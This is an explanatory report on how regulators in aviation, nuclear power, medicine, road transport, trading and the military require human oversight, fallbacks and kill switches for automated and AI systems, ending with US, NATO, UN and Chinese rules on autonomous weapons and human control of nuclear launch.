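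The FAA notes that the newest collision avoidance standard, ACAS X, replaced rules written for particular scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. Developers finish this work before ACAS X is installed on an aircraft. A pilot still moves the controls but has little freedom to reject the system's instructions, so classifying this arrangement as EASA Level 1 only because the pilot moves the controls would be misleading.

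### Nuclear power and the simplest technology

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) agreed on shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, but it is still the best indication of what the three regulators will ask a plant operator that wants to use AI.

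The regulators sort AI uses by the significance of a failure and by the AI's autonomy, which gives four regions:

| | AI assists a person | AI acts with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has minimal effect on safety or security** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3, such as help with designing a safety system | Region 4, such as an AI-optimised protection algorithm |

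In Region 3, people have time to verify the output before anyone uses it. For example, an engineer can recalculate the thickness of a pipe that an AI has designed. In Region 4, a person may understand the AI's output but lack the time to check it, so either the AI must work correctly or a sturdier system must limit the damage if the AI fails. The regulators add that in some uses, the consequences of failure may be so severe that a company would find it very hard to justify AI at all.

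A use that looks harmless can move out of the low-risk regions. The regulators describe an AI that studies maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends cutting some of the work. With less maintenance, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, which puts extra demands on its safety systems. The AI therefore makes an accident slightly more likely, even though it doesn't act on the reactor directly.

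The nuclear approach differs most clearly from the others in its preference for simplicity. Regulators want the technology for each job to be as simple as possible, so that engineers can understand how it may fail. Where a plant uses AI, they suggest pairing it with the simplest technology that can prevent the AI's unknown failures from causing harm. They also want independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on a single layer.

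Nuclear reactors already rely on automatic trips that shut them down without anyone's approval. Many designs follow a "30-minute rule", under which the safety analysis assumes that automatic systems handle an accident unaided for the first half hour. Nuclear regulators distinguish this automation, which follows rules written in advance, from AI that responds to situations nobody programmed it to handle. They have trusted machines to act alone for decades, so their caution about AI comes mainly from its unpredictability.

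An AI that helps operators in the control room would face a longer review. The regulators suggest that the plant first identify every existing standard that applies, including those for control rooms, software and the classification of safety functions. The plant would then use a gap analysis to find any issues the AI raises that those standards don't cover, and would need to address each one. Approval in one country would not bind the other two.

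US licensing rules also make it harder to use AI in nuclear plants. They have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. A plant can make some equipment changes without asking the NRC first, but it has traditionally needed a licence amendment if a change could cause a malfunction with a result that its safety analysis did not consider. Engineers would struggle to rule out such a malfunction in a neural network if they could not list the ways the network might fail.

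The best-known actual use, the document search at California's Diablo Canyon plant, is much less ambitious. The plant installed the program, Neutron Enterprise, in November 2024, and World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) describes it as reportedly the first generative AI on site at a US nuclear plant. It searches millions of pages of regulations and technical reports, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). This use fits Region 1 as long as workers open and read the original documents. If they acted on an AI summary of a safety procedure without checking it, an error could have the consequences of Region 3. The same supplier has since launched an assistant for the wider US nuclear fleet after a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

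### Medicine approves some changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review any change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. AI developers often want to retrain a model as new data arrive. If each update needs its own review, patients may be left with an older, less accurate version for months.

Congress created an alternative in 2022, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The maker can later make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

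- **Description of modifications:** exactly what the maker intends to change.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays from two brands of scanner. Its plan might allow retraining for a third brand, provided the new version still finds at least 90 percent of collapsed lungs in test images that the developers never used for training. If the new version finds 88 percent, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants the model to detect pneumonia as well, it needs a new review, because the plan does not cover that use.

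The plan should compare every new version with the one the FDA originally reviewed, or set a fixed minimum for performance. If it only required each version to be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower a detection rate from 90 percent to 80 percent even though every update passed.

Medicine comes closer than aviation to accepting AI that changes in service. The FDA's guidance covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. The maker must still define the permitted changes and tests beforehand, which limits what a model can learn from patients. The FDA can review the method for producing future versions, whereas aviation regulators expect to review the evidence for each new version.

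Automated insulin pumps are medical devices that can act alone and still have a simple fallback. People with type 1 diabetes need a steady background supply of insulin. Too much can cause unconsciousness or death, and too little can also be fatal over time. The FDA authorised Tandem's Control-IQ in December 2019. The system receives a glucose reading from a sensor every five minutes, predicts the level 30 minutes ahead, and raises, lowers or stops the background dose. Its algorithm is more conventional than a neural network, but the fallback would work the same way with either.

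If the pump receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, it stops adjusting insulin automatically and returns to the background rates stored in the patient's profile. The patient sets these rates for different times of day, usually with a doctor's help. The pump keeps delivering insulin because a patient cannot safely go without it for long. For pumps that receive commands from a separate controller, US rules similarly require the maker to ensure that treatment stays safe when the connection fails and when it returns, and to support this with test results.

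Reverting to the preset dose can restart insulin at the wrong moment. For example, the system may have stopped the insulin because it predicts that a sleeping patient's glucose will fall too low. If the sensor then loses contact, the pump reverts and may start delivering insulin again. The patient needs an alarm loud enough to wake them and profile settings that are updated for changes in weight and diet.

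### Stopping a driverless car safely

Road vehicles can stop if something goes wrong, but stopping does not always put them in a safe state. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car with a failing sensor might pull onto the hard shoulder and turn on its hazard lights. If there is no shoulder, it may have to stop in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it.

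UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets binding rules for automated lane-keeping in the countries that apply it. The car drives itself on suitable roads and alerts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. The driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a stop. The system must keep driving safely during those 10 seconds, in which the car travels about 360 metres at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows.

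A broader UN regulation would cover cars that need no driver. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft and sent it to WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect about six months after such a vote, so this one could not apply before 2027. The draft would require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, present a structured argument that its vehicles are safe, and report on their performance in service. The vehicles would have to meet the standard of a competent and careful human driver. The United States does not belong to the agreement that makes these regulations binding, and each state decides whether driverless cars may use its roads.

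Robotaxi companies also provide remote assistance. When a Waymo car meets a confusing scene, it can send its camera images to a staff member with a question, such as which lane is open. The staff member gives advice, but the car continues to steer and brake itself. Remote driving, in which a person steers the car from elsewhere, depends much more on a fast and reliable connection. California requires companies testing driverless cars to maintain a communication link with a remote operator.

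Waymo's freeway service showed a weakness in both safeguards. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing. Its robotaxis kept running on city streets.

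A fallback usually starts when the system detects a fault or recognises that it has reached its limits. A car that mistakes a closed road for an open one does neither. Its sensors and brakes may be working, so nothing triggers a stop or a request for remote help. Patrol cars that deliberately slow traffic are especially hard to handle because overtaking a slow vehicle is normally correct. Waymo's favourable crash statistics do not rule out this problem, because an average over many ordinary miles can hide poor performance in a rare situation.

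California responded with a fixed limit on where the cars could go. This works even if the cars cannot recognise a closure, but it also keeps them off freeways that are clear. A Californian law that took effect in July 2026 already provides a narrower tool. Emergency officials can send a company an electronic message marking an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. A car at 65 miles per hour covers more than two miles in that time, so the message helps most when officials send it before traffic reaches the closure.

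Stopping can also be the wrong action or come at the wrong moment, and the manoeuvre a vehicle makes to reach a minimal risk condition can itself cause harm. In October 2023, another driver's car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision. It dragged her about 20 feet because it had not detected that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

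### Trading limits and kill switches

Automated trading programs often act within thousandths of a second, so nobody approves each order they send. Regulators instead require firms to block dangerous orders automatically and to be able to stop all orders.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to a market, including those that let customers trade through their connection. A broker must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear wrong in price or size, or duplicate earlier orders. The broker must control these checks itself, so that customers cannot switch them off. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

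Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, showed in 2012 what could happen without effective limits. According to the SEC's later order, Knight's staff installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, customer orders triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop once an order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested the function, so it kept trading.

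In about 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight unintentionally ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares and having sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. The program contained no AI and followed its instructions exactly.

Staff had a chance to intervene before the market opened, when Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

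An automatic limit would have been much more useful. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing blocked orders when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of:

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

At that rate, Knight passed the limit in less than a second. If the losses built up evenly, a person with a perfect kill switch who needed five minutes to understand the problem would have used it only after the firm had lost roughly $50 million.

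Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight made this loss, and in 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement case under the rule. The loss therefore supports connecting limits to the machines that send orders, and testing that connection, more than it supports simply having a rule.

The EU's equivalent is a regulation known as RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. It covers firms that trade by algorithm, whether people wrote the algorithm's rules or a model learned them. Its safeguards include:

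- **Price collars** that block or cancel orders too far from a set price range.
- **Maximum order values and volumes** that stop a mistyped or miscalculated order from reaching the market.
- **Message limits** that prevent a program from flooding an exchange with orders.
- **Execution throttles** that disable a trading system after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
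- **Kill functionality** that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses.

Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so a firm that uses it late may still own billions in unwanted shares. The limits on each order provide most of the protection, and the kill function deals with harmful patterns that those limits miss, such as a program losing money steadily through thousands of small orders that each look normal.

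### When regulators insist on a human decision

Speed explains part of the difference between the sectors. A person has time to choose an airport or approve a maintenance plan, but cannot approve each trade or each movement of a steering wheel. Nuclear regulators also accept automation where people would be too slow, as in automatic shutdown systems, but they object to replacing a short rule that already works with an unpredictable model.

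It also matters whether someone can write down the boundary of safe behaviour. A trading firm can set a maximum order size, and a simple program can enforce it regardless of the strategy behind the order. An insulin pump can have a maximum dose and a stored background rate. But a pilot's decision to divert depends on weather, fuel, passengers and the state of the aircraft, so no single limit separates a good decision from a bad one.

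Robotaxis fit this pattern badly. They act alone, as trading programs do, but the limits of safe driving are much harder to write down. A rule can cap a car's speed or keep it off a freeway, but the car can't use a short rule to recognise every closed lane or police officer's signal, so it must rely on learned models for part of its safety function. Engineers find this use of AI the hardest to justify under existing functional safety standards. Regulators have allowed it on public roads, while aviation authorities still limit AI to less critical functions.

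Even sectors that accept full automation often bring a person back in after a failure. RTS 6 keeps a throttled trading system off until a designated employee restarts it. This gives the employee time to find out what went wrong before trading resumes, whereas Knight's staff had to diagnose their problem while losses grew by about $10 million a minute.

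## What do armed forces and arms-control talks require of military AI?

No treaty or Pentagon policy requires a person to approve each attack by an AI weapon. US policy lets a weapon choose and attack targets by itself within limits its commander has set, though senior officials must approve many such weapons twice before troops can use them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that policy as part of a push to adopt AI faster, while Congress considered writing much of the policy into law. UN talks on autonomous weapons have lasted more than a decade and will continue until 2028 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The American and Chinese leaders have agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have no such agreement on other weapons.

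### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person need not control the weapon manually but must take part in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

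A commander might study a stretch of sea, conclude that the only ships there are enemy warships, and launch a missile that picks its own target. The commander exercises judgment before the launch, but nobody confirms the target the missile picks, so there is no human in the loop. If nobody can recall the missile, there is no human on the loop either.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of one model do not. An operator who sends a drone against six tanks beside a bridge is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the drone tracks the tanks and times the strike itself. If the order is to attack any tank of a given model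 within 20 kilometres, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

Some cases are harder to classify. A homing missile that finds its target after launch is semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when its seeker turns on. Its classification therefore depends partly on the crew's behaviour, which the missile's designer cannot control. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the existing definitions.

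The directive does not apply to cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion could matter a great deal for AI, because a program that searches surveillance video and ranks possible targets for a planner may not count as a weapon, even if the planner accepts nearly every suggestion. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* links the argument over the directive partly to the Pentagon's use of AI systems in large operations, such as those in Venezuela and Iran. If targeting software shifts from advice to quasi-automation, as the Durham police program did, it may never undergo the directive's reviews.

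### Limits on each engagement

A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

This requirement resembles a deterministic safeguard, although the directive lets designers decide how to enforce it. For example, if a drone is allowed to search a marked area for 20 minutes, a short program separate from its target-recognition model could disarm the warhead when the time runs out or the drone leaves the area. Engineers could test that program thoroughly, but it would not stop the drone from mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle within the permitted area and time.

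Enemy action can defeat both responses. Jamming may prevent the drone from contacting its operator, so it needs to be able to end the engagement by itself. False satellite signals (spoofing) may make it miscalculate its position, so the boundary check needs a second source of navigation. The directive lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure that designers have to consider. Ending an attack is also not always safe, because the drone may have to come down with a live warhead.

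The directive's 2012 edition explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 edition drops that provision. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would now count as an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon can permit after a review, normally with senior approval.

Designers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no number for that level, so the officials who approve a weapon have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

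### Two reviews by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
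| **Third official** | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| **Human judgment** | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and procedures allow it |
| **Testing** | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
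| **Correction of faults** | The design limits the probability and consequences of failure | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| **Law** | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The first review can stop a bad design before the Pentagon has spent much money on it. By the second, officials have test results but may be reluctant to reject a weapon that has already cost billions. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so troops can try a prototype before the second review.

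An approved weapon needs both reviews again if a new version differs so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. The relevant differences are in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. This rule is poorly suited to drone warfare, where each side may change its tactics within weeks. If an enemy covers its vehicles with a new kind of netting, the drone's makers may want to retrain its recognition model at once. Somebody then has to decide whether the new model is "substantially" different, and a strict reading could send many updates back to the same few officials.

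The Pentagon could approve changes to military AI in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical AI. The approval could cover a retraining method, a set of permitted targets and a test that every new version must pass. The directive does not set out such a procedure, although officials could try to write their original approval broadly enough to cover expected updates.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.

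### Weapons that skip the reviews

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- **Defences for places and vehicles with people in them**, if an operator supervises them, they engage only materiel (equipment such as missiles, drones and vehicles), and they respond to attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle.
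- **Defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels** on operations, if an operator supervises them and they engage only materiel.
- **Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel**, such as a device that jams a drone's electronics.

Local defence is exempt because a ship under attack by twenty missiles may have less than a minute to respond, and a crew that had to approve each interception could lose the ship. An operator must still be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption covers only weapons used against materiel, so an automatic gun meant to shoot people approaching a base needs the full reviews. This limit does not protect the people inside a vehicle or aircraft, and US Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

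The developer of an exempt weapon must document why the exemption applies, once before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify the weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption, for example to take a gun approved for shooting down incoming rockets and set it to select enemy soldiers.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. Any official who conducts the reviews may request the waiver. On paper, the waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and design it to allow human judgment. But the reviews are the main check on whether a programme has met those duties, so without them a commander depends much more on the programme's own assurances.

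Congress has gradually added reporting duties. Under the defence law for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must brief congressional committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 law requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 law requires written notice within 30 days of a waiver, including the reason, the weapon it covers and how long it is expected to last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not tell the committees promptly if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period, and they recommend that Congress require an update when that happens.

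### What the tests must cover

The directive requires testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon within its scope, including those exempt from the senior reviews. The tests must use realistic conditions and an enemy that adapts. This is harder than testing most civilian AI because a capable enemy will look for ways to make the system fail. A model that finds tanks in ordinary photographs, for example, may fail when someone paints a false shape on a tank or puts a heated decoy beside it.

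Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour when the parts of a system work together, and check the weapon for cyber weaknesses. If the weapon contains AI, they must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms using new data.

The directive requires further tests when a weapon's software changes after it enters service, to check that critical safety features have not been weakened, and pays particular attention to operating states. A drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A table called a state transition matrix records which state can follow which. Suppose the original software lets the drone attack only after tracking a target, and an update allows it to go straight from returning to attacking. Each state may work as before, but nobody has tested the new transition. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can require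 new tests of the entire weapon after such a change.

The directive sets no minimum number of trials or maximum error rate. It assigns officials to develop thresholds for risk and reliability, which leaves the most important figures to other documents. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), in the Arms Control Association's magazine, reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the operational testing office's funding by two-thirds. A smaller office would have to oversee tests of more autonomous weapons with less capacity to challenge a programme's results.

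### Pressure to move faster

The Pentagon's leaders can change the directive, and they have strong political backing for faster adoption of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy uses the phrase "speed wins" and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Lawfare describes the strategy's aim as an "AI-first" fighting force.

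On 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) still calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and have clear lines of accountability, but it also calls for rapid access to the most advanced models from several companies. These aims can conflict, because a new model may arrive before anyone has finished testing the last one.

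The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The copy of the directive on the Pentagon's website is still the January 2023 text, with no amendments marked, so its rules appear to remain in force. The annual review could make changes more frequent. That could help if officials add tests for new kinds of AI, but they could also use each review to widen the exemptions.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its mission as building and sustaining cheap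 unmanned forces rapidly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment worth more than the drones it loses.

That mission statement does not mention human judgment, though the command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09. The greater difficulty is scale, because one operator may be able to supervise three drones closely, but an operator responsible for 300 can only watch a summary on a screen and respond to alerts. To use very many drones without very many operators, the Pentagon would have to rely more on judgments people make before launch, which the directive already allows.

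### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to give the rules a firmer legal basis in its June draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang reports that the draft would put the directive's review process into law and keep its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also specify much of what that standard requires:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon.
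- They must have a way to intervene or terminate its action.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- Controllers must receive enough data to monitor the weapon.
- The system must keep records of the targets it selects and the logic behind each selection.

The first two items would go further than the directive if Congress applied them to every autonomous weapon. A missile that finds a ship by itself after launch might need a data link so someone could call it off. Such a link costs money, and the enemy could jam or detect it. Manual control may also be a poor fail-safe for a weapon moving at several times the speed of sound; self-destruction would be more realistic.

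Target records would help investigators find the cause of a mistaken attack, though they would not prevent it. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they usually outnumber accidents. If a drone repeatedly locks on to ambulances and its operators cancel each attack, a shared record could reveal the fault before anyone dies.

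The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted these rules to support wider use of autonomous weapons. In its draft, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and according to its summary, the bill would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Republicans on the committee accepted rules largely based on a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

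The House draft was looser than the Senate's and lacked its detailed minimum standard. It would have given the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft did not address the directive's waiver, so it was unclear whether the Pentagon could still skip the reviews in an emergency.

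Negotiators released a joint text of the US defence bill on 8 December 2026. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) describes it as the compromise between the House and Senate, and it is not yet law. The first two titles of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contain several narrower sections on autonomy, including standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones and operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. Other sections cover the deputy directors of operational testing and an alternative way to test designated programmes.

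None of the section headings in those two titles matches the June framework or its nuclear launch ban. Negotiators may have kept them elsewhere, since the House had placed its update of autonomous weapons policy in a later title, on cyberspace. The announcement by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) does not list the provisions that survived. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the framework survived, and the committee's June wording cannot be assumed to be a legal requirement.

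### NATO, Britain and China

NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits its members to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the principle closest to human oversight, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy does not require a person to approve each target. NATO also has no equivalent of the Pentagon's two senior reviews, because each member country remains responsible for reviewing its own weapons.

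Britain's policy is more specific. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates. Britain therefore accepts some weapons that choose their own targets, much as the United States does. JSP 936, a 2024 rule book for the ministry, also requires it to assess and manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life. The rule book binds the ministry's staff and can bind suppliers through their contracts, but it is not a statute that an outside court can enforce directly.

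Chinese documents use stronger language about control. In a 2021 position paper, China called for weapon systems to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks distinguished acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can terminate it, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

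China's proposed ban would be very narrow if it covers only weapons with all five features. A lethal drone that selects its own targets would escape the ban if it had a working off switch, or if it stopped learning before deployment. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met the whole description. China's requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time is stricter than the US directive, which does not require a recall link for every missile. However, China has not published a review procedure as detailed as the Pentagon's, so it is hard to know how its forces apply the requirement.

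### The draft text in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and some mines. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts that first met in 2017. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, has circulated successive versions of a draft called the "rolling text".

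The draft has two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. These include inherently indiscriminate weapons, which nobody can direct at a military target. The second would allow other autonomous weapons under conditions that include context-appropriate human judgement and control.

That phrase combines the American preference for "judgment" with other states' demand for "control". The versions from 2024 and 2025 would require people to understand a weapon well enough to anticipate its effects in the circumstances where they use it. People would also have to limit its targets, where and how long it operates, and the scale of its attacks. Other measures include training, legal review and, in some cases, a way to deactivate the weapon. These requirements would not always put a human in the loop.

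Context determines how strict the limits should be. A commander might let a weapon spend an hour searching the open sea for warships, because few civilian objects there resemble a warship and radar can track those that do. In a town, a school bus could enter the area within seconds, so the commander might need to watch continuously or choose another weapon.

Limiting how long a weapon can operate also limits the area it can reach. A drone that flies at 120 km/h for 30 minutes can reach any point within 60 km of its launch site, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If the commander cuts the flight to 10 minutes, the radius falls to 20 km and the area to about 1,260 square kilometres, a ninth of the original. The commander then has far fewer roads and villages to check, and the information about them is more recent when the drone attacks.

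Critics can fairly object that the first tier adds little to existing law, which already prohibits any weapon that nobody can use lawfully. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed a wider ban covering weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as weapons designed to target people. Under that proposal, a drone could, within limits, select an empty radar station as a target, but not a soldier.

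### No mandate for a treaty

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so opposition from powers including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate, Jurist reported. The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument. States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

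This goes slightly further than the previous mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. Supporters' main legal argument is that the law of war was not written for automated targeting decisions. It requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to judge whether expected civilian harm would be excessive. These duties fall on people, and a commander may be unable to make that judgment without knowing which target the weapon will strike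 or when.

Supporters of a binding treaty also want clearer responsibility. If a weapon attacks a hospital, the commander may blame the software, the manufacturer may blame how troops used the weapon, and a court may find that nobody intended the attack. A treaty could require states to identify a responsible person before each operation. It would also be harder to abandon than a national policy like Directive 3000.09, which one government can rewrite.

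Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. It also raised procedural objections at the conference. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Opponents of an early treaty can also argue that a badly worded ban might cover missile defences, or stop armies from using AI that makes fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. This argument is strongest for weapons that defend a small area against objects. It is much weaker for weapons that seek out people across a city, where nobody has yet shown publicly that a machine can reliably recognise a soldier who is surrendering.

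Either side's proposal would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update may let a drone that needed human approval one day choose its own targets the next. A treaty could require states to keep target records, but few would show them to an enemy during a war. Binding rules might still influence what companies build and what commanders expect to have to defend in court, even if inspectors could not detect every violation.

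States that want a treaty could leave the consensus process. Canada led negotiations on the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, and Norway did the same for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. States could also use the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority and adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both bans, and a new treaty without them would not bind the countries with the largest programmes.

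### Human control of nuclear launch

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint commitment on this at the leader level. The statement is political, with no inspections or penalties, and it does not cover Russia or any other nuclear power. It also does not define human control, so a president who had one minute to accept or reject an AI's recommendation would still formally have made the decision.

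US policy had already gone further in one respect. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch itself to the warnings and assessments that reach the president. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year.

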